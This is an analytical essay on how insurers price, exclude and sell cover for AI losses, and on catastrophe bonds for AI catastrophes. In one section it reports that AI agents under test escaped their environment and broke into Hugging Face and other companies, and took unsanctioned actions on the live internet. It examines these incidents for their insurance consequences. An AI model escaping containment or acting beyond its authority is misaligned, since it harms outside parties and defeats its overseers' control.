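Insurers raised premiums after Hurricane Andrew, as they did after the September 2001 attacks. Vasiljevic and colleagues report that Kunreuther and Pauly attribute the increase after Andrew to how prominent the disaster was in insurers' minds, an example of the availability heuristic. Reinsurance prices tend to fall as time passes after a disaster. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that reinsurers may give recent losses too much weight at first, but add that a surplus of capital can also lower prices.

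A large increase can be a sensible response to new information rather than a product of fear. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that the annual probability of a major attack is 1 in 1,000, and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 20. Its average estimate is 0.59%, or about 1 in 170. If an attack happens the next year, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the higher figure is right from 10% to about 85%, and the new average is about 4.3%, or 1 in 24. The insurer should now expect about seven times as much in claims as before.

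Insurers may also have learned in 2001 that their losses were more closely linked than they had thought. An insurer needs more capital for the same expected claims once it discovers that one attack can trigger six types of policy. But the industry had less capital after paying $32.5 billion in claims, and investors can demand a higher return when capital is scarce.

The Chicago quote shows how hard it is to tell these reasons apart. At $6.95 million for $150 million of cover, the premium would equal expected claims if the annual chance of a full loss were about 1 in 22. If 50 large airports had each faced that risk, insurers would have expected more than two full losses a year, which is hard to believe even for the autumn of 2001, so the price could reflect panic. But it could also reflect an insurer that could not spread the risk. If the insurer had to hold the whole $150 million in capital,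 at a cost of 10% a year, the capital alone would have cost $15 million, more than twice the quote.

Better evidence would come from cases in which the explanations predict different things.

| Evidence | If insurers learned something | If they lost capital | If they overreacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums for unrelated risks | Little change | Rise | Little change |
| Insurers with plenty of capital | Charge more for the risk | Sell more of the cover | Charge more or stop selling |
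| New capital enters the market | Premiums stay high | Premiums fall | Premiums stay high until memories fade |
| Frightening near miss with no claims | Premiums rise if it revealed something new | No change | Premiums rise anyway |

Some of the evidence from 2001 suggests that insurers pulled back because they had lost capital. Trout notes that they raised prices and reduced cover even for risks other than terrorism. Chicago's airports received warnings that their ordinary property and liability premiums might double, triple or quadruple. Berkshire, which still had ample capital, sold more very large policies while weaker reinsurers held back, and Buffett described its financial strength as a competitive advantage. He also refused to insure many towers in one city unless the policies excluded a nuclear explosion and the fires that would follow, which suggests that he had learned to look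 for linked losses.

Other evidence fits overreaction better, or at least an inability to judge the risk. Insurers cancelled war and terrorism cover at every airport, regardless of size or location, so they were not responding carefully to differences in danger. The insurer of a Chicago toll bridge declined to renew the policy and could not quote a new rate, saying only that it would rise by more than 30%. Insurers may have needed time to work out what they already owed and what else they were exposed to, so a brief withdrawal could be prudent, but it would be harder to justify the longer it continued after that.

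Until 2014, most American airlines bought war-risk insurance from the federal government, at premiums based on prices before the September 11 attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance*, the number of airlines buying it then fell as private insurers offered more cover. By then capital had returned, memories had faded and airport security had changed. Any of these could have made private insurers more willing to sell, so the slow recovery of aviation cover doesn't show why they did.

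Near misses would make a better test for AI, because they leave insurers' capital intact. If a model failure made headlines but caused no claims, researchers could ask underwriters to estimate the probability and size of a future loss, and compare their answers with estimates collected before the failure. They could also compare the premiums the same underwriters quoted before and after it. If premiums rose much more than the estimates, beliefs about average losses could not explain the whole increase. If the estimates rose too, researchers would have to check whether the failure had revealed a new danger or only reminded underwriters of one they already knew about.

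## How insurers now limit and sell cover for AI losses

By December 2026, American insurers were allowed to exclude AI losses from many ordinary business policies, but seemed to have done so sparingly. A few sold policies written specifically for AI, with limits of up to about $50 million. Most companies with cover for an AI loss still had it through older policies that did not mention AI.

### Cover that nobody wrote for AI

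Business policies usually define a loss by what happened rather than by the tool involved. A consultant's professional liability policy, for example, pays when a negligent mistake harms a client. If the consultant copies a false figure from a chatbot into a report, the insurer may well have to pay, even though nobody considered chatbots when writing the policy. Silent cover arises this way in many types of insurance.

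National Law Review expects disputes over whether existing policies cover AI, so CSIS seems too confident in considering it generally agreed that they do. General liability insurance pays for injuries and damage caused by an accident, and an insurer could argue that an AI system's output was not an accident. A professional liability insurer could argue that someone who relied on AI was not exercising professional judgement. Many employment policies also do not say clearly whether they cover discrimination by an automated hiring tool.

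Product liability insurance may pay when an AI system physically injures someone, but not when it discriminates against them or loses their money, according to *Gallagher Re*, Captive.com's summary of research by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re.

Where silent cover applies, it can be worth more to the policyholder than a policy that names AI. A policy that covers negligent mistakes includes those no underwriter has imagined, while an AI policy may pay only for the failures it lists. Insurers dislike silent cover because they can't price losses they haven't thought of.

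### The estimate that over 90% is silent

According to a widely repeated estimate, more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) attributes the estimate to a July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* article, credits it to the broker Aon. Both may be citing the same source, because the July report is probably the paper by Trout and colleagues, which Kevin Kalinich of Aon co-wrote. The report and the paper include the same $100 billion disaster.

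Accounts also differ on what the percentage refers to. PYMNTS applies it to insurers' exposure to AI in general, CSIS to their exposure to AI agents, and the Hindustan Times to the AI risks that insurance covers. Neither news article explains the calculation, and the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose insurers have sold ordinary policies with total limits of $50 billion to companies that use AI, and AI policies with total limits of $500 million. Measured by limits, 99% of the exposure is silent. But if insurers expect AI claims to equal 0.02% of the limits on the ordinary policies and 2% on the AI policies, expected claims are $10 million for each group, so only half of the expected loss is silent.

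A table based on another Aon analysis appears to contradict the estimate, but it counts combinations of risks and insurance types rather than money. The table, which the Geneva Association adapted and CSIS reproduces, compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. Many of the exclusions have little to do with AI. For instance, a company needs a separate crime policy to insure against the theft of its funds, whether or not the thief used a deepfake.

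A silent share above 90% is plausible because AI policies are so new and their limits so low. The claim that silent exposure is "largely unpriced" needs qualifying, because last year's premiums already included something for a chatbot that gives the same bad advice call-centre staff used to give. Insurers are more likely to have charged nothing for losses that people could not have caused, such as those from giving a million customers the same wrong answer in a day.

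### Verisk's three exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American business insurers base their policies on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

CG 40 47, the broadest form, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy. Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims. CG 40 48 removes only cover for personal and advertising injury and leaves cover for physical harm in place. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work. The table applies the forms to four losses.

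| Loss | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | CG 35 08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot defames a competitor | Excluded | Excluded | No effect |
| An AI-written brochure copies a photograph | Excluded | Excluded | No effect |
| AI-written instructions for a dishwasher cause a flood | Excluded | No effect | Excluded |
| An AI agent cancels a client's orders, and the client loses sales | No effect | No effect | No effect |

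None of the three forms affects cover for the cancelled orders, because general liability insurance would not usually pay for a purely financial loss anyway. The client would sue, and the company would claim on its professional or technology liability policy. Many of the losses people expect from AI agents are purely financial, so these forms matter less for agents than their prominence suggests.

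W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, proposed much broader wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products or services that incorporate it. CSIS points out that an allegation is enough. Suppose a customer slips on a wet floor in a shop, and her lawyer alleges that AI software scheduled the cleaning badly. The insurer could refuse to pay even if the software had nothing to do with the fall. Her lawyer might prefer not to mention AI, since the shop is better able to pay if its insurance covers the claim.

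Small differences in an exclusion's wording can change how many claims it bars. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with broader exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. The broader kind may apply even when AI played only an incidental part, especially if the policy's definition of AI extends to "similar automated decision-making systems", which, read literally, could include a thermostat.

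### Permission sought and exclusions used

Insurers in most American states must file new policy wording with a regulator. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions during the year. It also cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

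These numbers exaggerate how many insurers have made a decision about AI. If the review counted every state, subsidiary and form separately, a single group with five subsidiaries that filed all three Verisk forms in 49 states would account for 735 filings. Insurers may also file without intending to use the wording. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would probably increase over time, but that it had no plans to implement its exclusions. A spokesman later told the *Wall Street Journal* that AIG automatically adopts the standard forms, as many insurers do. Chubb also has the option to use the Verisk exclusions. Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, as AIG and Berkley did, but the request doesn't show that its customers have lost cover.

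There is much less evidence that insurers are actually using AI exclusions. Bloomberg Law describes their rollout as limited so far, and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data or professional services, that insurers could apply to AI claims. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expected insurers to start using the new forms soon, but that nobody would know how widely until policies came up for renewal.

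Professional liability insurers seem to have moved faster. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026 they went from saying nothing about AI to either naming it or excluding it absolutely, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers have also added absolute AI exclusions to some policies for company directors and pension fund managers. A director with such a policy could have no cover if shareholders sued over the company's use of AI.

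Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. In a letter to the insurers, Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's broking business, called such exclusions a "backward step", but accepted that agents and autonomous decisions create some new exposures for which brokers, insurers and clients will need a solution.

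### How one incident fares under different terms

An insurer that doesn't exclude AI can still limit how much it pays. Suppose a payroll company's AI agent miscalculates tax for 200 clients after a model update, and each client claims $100,000, or $20 million in total. The company's professional liability policy has a limit of $5 million per event and $10 million per year. The company pays the first $50,000 of each event.

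The payment depends on how many events there were. If the faulty update was one event, the insurer deducts $50,000 once and pays its $5 million limit. If each client's loss was a separate event, the insurer deducts $50,000 from each claim and pays the remaining $50,000, for a total of $10 million. A policy's aggregation clause states when several losses count as one.

If the deductible were raised to $100,000, the company would instead benefit from having the losses counted as a single event. It would still collect $5 million for one event, but nothing for 200 separate events, because no claim would exceed the deductible.

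The insurer could also add a sublimit, or lower cap, for AI losses. CSIS describes sublimits as the main alternative to exclusions, used mostly in cyber and professional liability policies. The last row of the table assumes a sublimit of $1 million a year.

| Policy terms | One event | 200 separate events |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 deductible | $5 million | $10 million |
| $100,000 deductible | $5 million | Nothing |
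| $50,000 deductible, $1 million AI sublimit | $1 million | $1 million |

Even under the best of these terms, the company bears half the loss. Under the sublimit it bears 95%, although it could truthfully tell clients it has a $10 million policy that covers AI.

Courts may have to decide what counts as one event when AI agents act on their own. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, notes that thousands of actions by AI agents could count as one event, several attacks or a series of events with one cause. The answer could make a policy very valuable or worthless.

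In a recent English case over Covid-19, the amount reinsurers owed depended on the meaning of "event". The insurer WRBC had paid 174 claims for cancelled conferences and exhibitions, most of them below $1 million, and then claimed on its reinsurance, which had a $1 million deductible for each event. The reinsurers argued that each cancellation was a separate event, so they would owe little or nothing on most of them. The High Court held that the event was the government measure restricting gatherings, as Mondaq's *"Event" Aggregation Wording Considered In Reinsurance Claim* explains. WRBC could therefore group its losses by jurisdiction, across six American states and England, and bear far fewer deductibles.

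If a court read a reinsurance contract the same way after a model failure, it might treat the faulty update as the event. An insurer with hundreds of small claims from different customers could then add them together and pass most of the total to its reinsurers. But the judgment depended on the wording of two contracts, and reinsurers can write a narrower definition of an event into new ones.

### What is known about reinsurers' terms

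Reinsurance contracts are private, so little is publicly known about what reinsurers require of insurers that cover AI. The clearest comments come from the brokers who arrange the contracts. CSIS quotes Lockton Re as saying in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks, so they probably cover more than they intend to. Gallagher Re concluded in June that insurers could not properly evaluate the most advanced models, because developers restrict access to some of them and the models' scores on public tests have reached the ceiling. These comments suggest what a reinsurer would ask, but they don't show what any reinsurer has required.

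An insurer is in most danger if its reinsurance excludes AI while its own policies do not mention it. Suppose it expects to keep the first $10 million of a $50 million AI loss and recover the other $40 million from its reinsurer. If the reinsurer has excluded AI, the insurer must bear the full $50 million. An insurer could therefore have good reason to exclude AI from its own policies to match its reinsurance, even if it thought the risk acceptable.

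### What AI policies pay for

Most of the policies in the next table are less than two years old, though Munich Re has sold its product since 2018. Each limit is the highest reported for a single customer, and the figures come mainly from CSIS.

| Seller | What the policy pays for | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI model that performs worse than agreed | $50 million |
| AIUC | AI losses at customers such as ElevenLabs, a voice-software company | $50 million |
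| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and breaches of regulation | $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Not given |
| HSB | Injury, property damage and advertising claims at small businesses | Not given |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | Agents that exceed their authority, leak data or give unsafe output | Not given |

Munich Re and its customer agree on a measure of performance, such as an error rate, before the policy starts. Suppose a lender uses AI to screen 10,000 mortgage applications and the agreed error rate is 2%. If the model gets 5% wrong, it makes 500 errors instead of 200. At $10,000 each, the 300 extra errors would cost $3 million. This kind of policy can pay without a lawsuit or an argument over negligence if both sides can measure the errors. It suits a model with a narrow task much better than an agent whose tasks keep changing.

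Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, is "claims-made", meaning it pays for lawsuits brought while the policy is in force. A company that didn't renew would have no cover for a later lawsuit, even if the mistake happened while it was insured. This protects Testudo from claims that surface a decade after the policy ends.

Cowbell, a cyber insurer, is aiming a product at small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it covers payments sent to the wrong place, runaway charges for AI use and the cost of correcting bad output, as well as claims from people the agent has harmed. Few other products combine first-party and liability cover for an agent's mistakes.

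Other insurers have added AI cover to existing policies. CFC did so in seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL has offered an AI addition to its cyber policy since October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a law firm whose staff use ChatGPT could not benefit from it. CSIS thinks insurers find it easier to cover a company that controls the model, because the underwriter can check how the company trained and tested it.

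A policy may also not cover the AI a buyer uses. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies apply only to a model named in advance and used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A company that replaced its model mid-year could lose cover under the first kind of policy, and the black-box exclusion could affect almost anyone using a large language model.

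A $25 million limit may be plenty for a small business but only a small part of what a large one needs. Insurers have little reason to offer more because they fear many claims at once. A company could stack policies in a tower, but reaching $300 million would take six insurers offering $50 million each. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

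### How developers insure themselves

OpenAI has reportedly obtained at most that same $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, through Aon. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it. He has an interest in selling more AI insurance, but the developers also report a shortage.

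CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that Anthropic believes its existing insurance may be insufficient even for more ordinary liabilities and regulatory action. The warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophic loss is, because a company has good reason to list the worst that could happen in such a filing, where investors may sue over a risk it left out.

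Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that cover for its directors was becoming more expensive. Anthropic has also promised some uncapped indemnities, which commit it to compensating others for losses without an upper limit. These could cost Anthropic more than any policy it can buy would pay out.

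OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A developer that put $500 million into a captive could use that money to pay claims and could try to buy reinsurance for larger losses, but it would still bear the first $500 million of losses itself. CSIS calls a captive a partition of the balance sheet for this reason, and notes that it does nothing for the developer's customers. Econofact also describes a simpler form of self-insurance, in which the developer reserves some of the money it raises from investors.

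Developers have reasons to buy policies that are far too small to cover their worst losses. According to the *Wall Street Journal* article, a policy can reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. This reassurance has some value if the insurer tested the system thoroughly. But an insurer that risks only $50 million has much less reason to look for a failure that would cause $10 billion in losses than for one that would cause $50 million.

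### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had attacked outside companies during tests, and Meta reported in August that one of its models had done the same. The UK's AI Security Institute then found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. According to CSIS, none of the break-ins caused substantial harm.

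Underwriters now had a real case of an AI system attacking without being told to, where before they had to imagine one. They could use it to work out who would have paid if the agents had destroyed data.

The victim would be fairly well covered. Stewarts explains that typical cyber policies pay for losses from unauthorised access, malicious code and similar events, whoever or whatever is responsible. A victim could claim for restoring its data and for income lost while its systems were down. Its customers might need broader policies, because their own systems would be untouched.

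The company that ran the agents could have more trouble claiming on its insurance. Its cyber policy might not cover an attack on someone else, and its professional liability insurer would usually pay only if the company had done something wrong, such as failing to contain the agents. A general liability policy might apply, depending on the legal basis of the claim. Many policies exclude intentional harm, so an insurer might also argue that the attack was deliberate. Stewarts thinks the company should reply that only people can have intentions, but no court seems to have settled the point.

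Some of these disputes may depend on how a policy defines "user". CSIS describes advice to security chiefs, written after the Hugging Face attack, to check this definition. If a user must be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover anything an AI agent does.

Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, before the attack became public and 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged its part in it. CSIS cites the drafting as an example of the market reacting to these events, but the break-ins can't have prompted it, though they may have made insurers keener to use the exclusions. Months later, Verisk was still only considering the new forms.

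When Stewarts published its article in December, cyber insurers had not widely adopted exclusions that would have denied Hugging Face cover. *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026) reported in October that the head of cyber insurance at HSB, part of Munich Re, wanted to keep AI-powered attacks within cyber cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a similar argument from Studer of Marsh, that where AI is a development of an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate its part in causing a loss from everything else. For example, if a hacker used AI only to write one email, an insurer with an AI exclusion would have to argue about that email's part in the loss.

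The public evidence up to December points to wording reviews, a draft exclusion and some new products, but no general change in cyber terms. Cowbell's new policy covers agents that exceed their authority, though it may not be a response to the break-ins. Policies usually run for a year, so many insurers had no chance to change their terms between July and December. They also had few claims to justify a change, and brokers were ready to move business to other insurers. Insurers can impose a broad cyber exclusion when they are worried enough, as they have for attacks by states since Lloyd's issued instructions in 2022 and 2024.

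Ordinary crime may change cyber insurance prices more than escaped test agents do. Suppose an attack on a small company costs a criminal $20,000 in labour and has a 5% chance of producing a $200,000 ransom. The expected income is $10,000, so the attack isn't worth attempting unless AI cuts the cost, say to $500. William Altman of the modelling firm CyberCube makes this argument, and criminals have begun to use AI in this way. In July the security company Sysdig documented a ransom attack in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did everything else. Defenders also have less time to respond. Gallagher Re estimates that the gap between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from over two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

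### Are the warnings exaggerated?

PYMNTS reports that some people in the insurance industry think talk of silent AI exposure is overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Sellers of these products do supply much of the evidence. AIUC helped produce the 90% estimate, and Testudo compiled the figures behind the claim that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The count started when hardly anyone used generative AI, and a cumulative count cannot fall.

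Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, told analysts in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Marsh has an interest in reassuring insurers, because it earns money by finding cover for its clients and opposes exclusions. But in a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. This doesn't mean that one company in five has had such a loss, since one professional may have hundreds of customers, and many of the losses may have been too small to claim for.

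A low number of claims so far would be reassuring about everyday chatbot errors, but not about a rare failure that causes losses under thousands of policies. The critics are probably right that insurers could absorb today's AI losses without new products. But they have offered no better evidence than AIUC has about rare, very large losses.

CSIS fears that insurers will withdraw too far from covering AI and slow its adoption. It argues that many businesses in effect can't do what they can't insure, because customers often refuse to deal with suppliers without proof of insurance. Its main example is the sanctions of 2012, when tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their liability insurance and could no longer unload at most major ports. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani likewise says that fear of liability has held back AI at larger companies.

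Cyber insurance is a closer comparison than the tanker example, because ports require tankers to be insured and hardly anyone requires a company to insure its chatbot. CSIS describes how insurers removed digital risks from general liability policies during the 2000s and 2010s while a separate cyber market slowly grew. Businesses kept moving online throughout, often with little or no cover. Exclusions for AI could still slow its use where a mistake can injure someone or ruin a client, as in medicine or engineering, and where customers insist on a certificate of insurance.

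Refusing to allow exclusions could also leave some companies without cover. National Law Review points out that an insurer that can't exclude AI losses from a policy may decline to insure companies that use AI. A small manufacturer that uses a chatbot to draft its brochures could then lose cover for its whole factory, which would be worse for it than losing cover for the brochures alone.

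## Catastrophe bonds for AI losses

AI developers want more cover than insurers will sell them. Pension funds, hedge funds and other investors have far more money than insurers do, and they already take on hurricane and earthquake risk by buying catastrophe bonds. *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, the front page of the trade news service Artemis, put the value of outstanding bonds at $67.6 billion in late November 2026. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Eling thinks such tools could become more important for AI. Nobody seems to have sold a catastrophe bond for AI losses yet, so bonds that cover cyberattacks are the best guide to how one might work and what it might cost.

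### From the sponsor to the investor

The company that wants protection, known as the sponsor, sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. Investors pay their principal to this entity, which holds it in a trust, usually invested in very safe assets such as US government debt. Investors receive a coupon made up of the premium the sponsor pays and whatever the trust earns. If the disaster defined in the contract happens, the trust pays the sponsor, and investors lose some or all of their principal. Otherwise they get it back when the bond matures.

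Suppose an insurer sponsors a one-year bond with a principal of $100 million. The trust earns 4%, the insurer pays another 10%, and there is a 2% chance of a disaster that uses up the whole principal. For simplicity, assume that investors receive the full coupon whether or not the disaster happens.

| | No disaster (98%) | Disaster (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal returned | $100 million | Nothing |
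| Coupon | $14 million | $14 million |
| Investors' gain or loss | $14 million gain | $86 million loss |

The investors' expected return is 0.98 × $14 million − 0.02 × $86 million, or $12 million, which is 12% of the principal, compared with the 4% they could have earned safely. The insurer pays $10 million for cover with an expected payout of $2 million. Investors call the ratio of these two amounts the multiple, which is five here.

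Real cyber bonds have had similar terms. Insurance Journal reported that the insurer Axis agreed in 2023 to pay 9.75% a year on top of the return from a Treasury money market fund. In late 2025, Beazley, another insurer, sold a $300 million bond in three parts. Artemis reported that the riskiest part had an expected loss of 2.05% a year and a spread (the payment above the trust's earnings) of 10.5%.

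### Deciding when the bond pays

Many bonds base their payout on the sponsor's actual claims. For example, a bond might cover the part of an insurer's losses from a single cyberattack that falls between $500 million and $600 million. If claims reached $560 million, the trust would pay the insurer $60 million. The Geneva Association (2024) found that most of the recent cyber bonds were of this type, because investors wanted exposure only to rare, extreme events. The sponsor recovers roughly what it lost within the covered range, but investors depend on its records and may wait years for the final total.

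Other bonds pay out based on a measurement that the sponsor can't influence, such as a storm's air pressure and position. A weather agency publishes the figures, so there is little to dispute. Jamaica received the full $150 million from its 2024 bond after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The drawback is basis risk, a mismatch between the payment and the loss. For example, a storm just short of the threshold can wreck a town without triggering a payment.

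Either approach could work for AI only with a defined event, an independent judge and a test of what caused the loss.

| Trigger | Event to define | Possible judge | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's claims | Which claims belong to one AI failure | Claims auditor or court | Did the AI system cause the harm? |
| Technical measurement | For example, an outage of more than 48 hours | Investigator with access to the developer's logs | Was the named model responsible for the event? |
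| Losses across the industry | AI losses above a set total | Organisation that collects insurers' claims | Which losses would not have happened without AI? |

A bond based on a technical measurement could easily pay for the wrong event. If it paid whenever a developer's agents broke into another company's computers, it would have paid in full after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which did no substantial damage. The same bond would pay nothing if a model gave wrong financial advice for six months. The developer would hold most of the evidence and also stand to collect the money, so investors would need an outside investigator with the right to inspect the logs.

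The hardest part of designing a bond based on industry losses is deciding which losses to attribute to AI. If the total included every loss that involved AI, it would rise as more criminals used AI, even if they would have carried out the same attacks without it. A stricter test would count only losses from attacks that would have failed without AI, but often nobody could tell which attacks those were.

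Sponsors and investors haven't settled such definitions even for cyberattacks. The Geneva Association reports that cyber bonds differ in which events they cover and over what period, and in how they exclude war and critical infrastructure failures.

### The proposal for developers to issue bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that the companies developing the most advanced models sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves. Hedge funds and specialist catastrophe funds would be the natural buyers. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a new Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of the developer's safety practices. Safety-linked terms have some precedent. GARP (2025) describes a $600 million bond, sponsored by a North Carolina insurance association, that rewarded work done before a disaster to reduce damage. Several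 earlier attempts at such a bond had failed.

The proposal leaves open what would trigger a payout. It describes court awards as accurate but slow. A measured technical failure, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment but might not indicate a catastrophe. As a compromise, the money could go into escrow when the technical failure occurred and to the victims once a court had confirmed liability. This would prevent a payout for a harmless failure, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

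AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and estimates that developers would pay 10 to 14% of the principal a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the article, this amount is a floor, and the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Even the larger initial amount, which would have to cover five companies, is only a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. That amount may also be optimistic, because it assumes payments of 5 to 7 times the expected loss. Investors recently charged Beazley close to that, but Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* gives multiples of 10.5 to 11.3 for two bonds that Beazley sold in 2024. At those rates, developers would pay 21 to 23% of the principal, and the same $50 million would buy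 only about $220 million to $240 million of cover. Investors would probably find a developer's first AI bond harder to judge than an established insurer's cyber bond.

Under the proposal, bond prices would also provide evidence about the risk. Investors could compare developers, and reinsurers could use the bonds to learn what AI catastrophe risk costs. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

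### Collateral and hidden information

Trout and colleagues include catastrophe bonds in their plan for AI catastrophes but expect them to be expensive, because the trust behind each bond must hold the full amount it might have to pay. A reinsurer can back many contracts with the same capital. If it covered ten independent risks, each with a 2% annual chance of a $100 million loss, $200 million would cover all its claims in more than 99.9% of years. Ten separate bonds for the same risks would tie up $1 billion. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these deals, says that for data centres, traditional reinsurers can take on more risk than bond investors because they use leverage.

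This objection is weaker for a defect in a shared model. If one defect caused all ten losses, the reinsurer would also need the full $1 billion. It could still use that capital to cover hurricanes, which a bond's trust cannot do. But the bond's money is already in the trust, whereas the reinsurer might be insolvent after a disaster that hit all its customers.

Trout and colleagues also point out that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover across the whole market. But bonds matter more for the largest losses. When Beazley completed its $300 million bond, it had $670 million of cyber bonds in place and more than $1 billion of other cyber excess-of-loss cover, according to The Royal Gazette's *Beazley secures $300m cyber cat bond in Bermuda vehicle*. Bonds therefore provided up to 40% of this cover.

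Their most serious objection is that a developer knows far more than investors about its models and security. It might be keenest to sell a bond just after its own tests had gone badly, so investors would face the same adverse selection as insurers. Because someone would have to assess each developer before it could sell a bond, Trout and colleagues conclude that bonds can't replace standards, audits and underwriting. Trout's employer is involved in all three, but the argument holds regardless.

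AI Frontiers accepts part of this, since it would require developers to publish risk data and submit to outside audits. Disclosure may already have helped cyber sponsors. The rating agency AM Best, whose report Artemis summarises, suggests that Beazley and Chubb got lower multiples partly because they were open about their portfolios and models. But a developer's bond would cover losses from the developer's own decisions, some made after investors had bought the bond, whereas a cyber insurer's losses come from thousands of customers it doesn't control.

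### What the price would reveal

As with an insurer's quote, a bond's price depends only partly on the estimated risk. Its spread is the expected loss times a multiple, which averaged 2.97 for property bonds in 2025. At that multiple, a spread of 10.5% implies an expected loss of about 3.5% a year, but at 11.3, the multiple on one of Beazley's 2024 bonds, it implies only 0.9%. Beazley's multiples fell to between 5.1 and 8.5 within about two years, and analysts disagree about why. Executives at Gallagher Securities, a broker, think investors have largely stopped charging extra for novelty, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded*, while AM Best thinks some of that charge remains.

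An unsold bond would be just as ambiguous, because investors might fear an AI catastrophe or distrust the trigger. Issuance can also be low because sponsors hold back. No insurer had issued a widely tradable cyber bond in the first eight months of 2026, although investors were willing to buy, according to Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). Brittany Baker of the modelling firm CyberCube told Artemis that this was largely a matter of price, and that sponsors would show more interest once bonds became cheaper and traditional reinsurance more expensive.

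A catastrophe bond's coupon, like an insurance premium, would not reflect the risk of extinction, because investors could neither collect nor spend their money afterwards. For a severe but survivable disaster, investors would charge more than the probability alone would justify, because they would lose their principal just when their shares had also fallen. AI Frontiers acknowledges this effect and suggests that investors could offset it by betting against technology shares, but this would work only if the other party to the bet could still pay.

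Leaving aside investors' other charges, the spread on a bond that loses all its principal in any of several disasters is roughly

*s* = Σ *pᵢmᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of each disaster and *mᵢ* is the value of a dollar to investors after it, compared with a dollar in a normal year. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Disaster | Annual probability | Value of a dollar afterwards | Contribution to spread |
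|---|---|---|---|
| Contained accident | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Accident with a market crash | 0.5% | 3 | 1.5% |
| Human extinction | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

The total probability of disaster is 2% and the spread is 2.5%. If the chance of extinction rose to 5%, the spread would hardly change. People might save less if they expected to die soon, which could raise interest rates, but that would affect ordinary bonds too. A low spread on AI catastrophe bonds would therefore not be evidence that extinction was unlikely.

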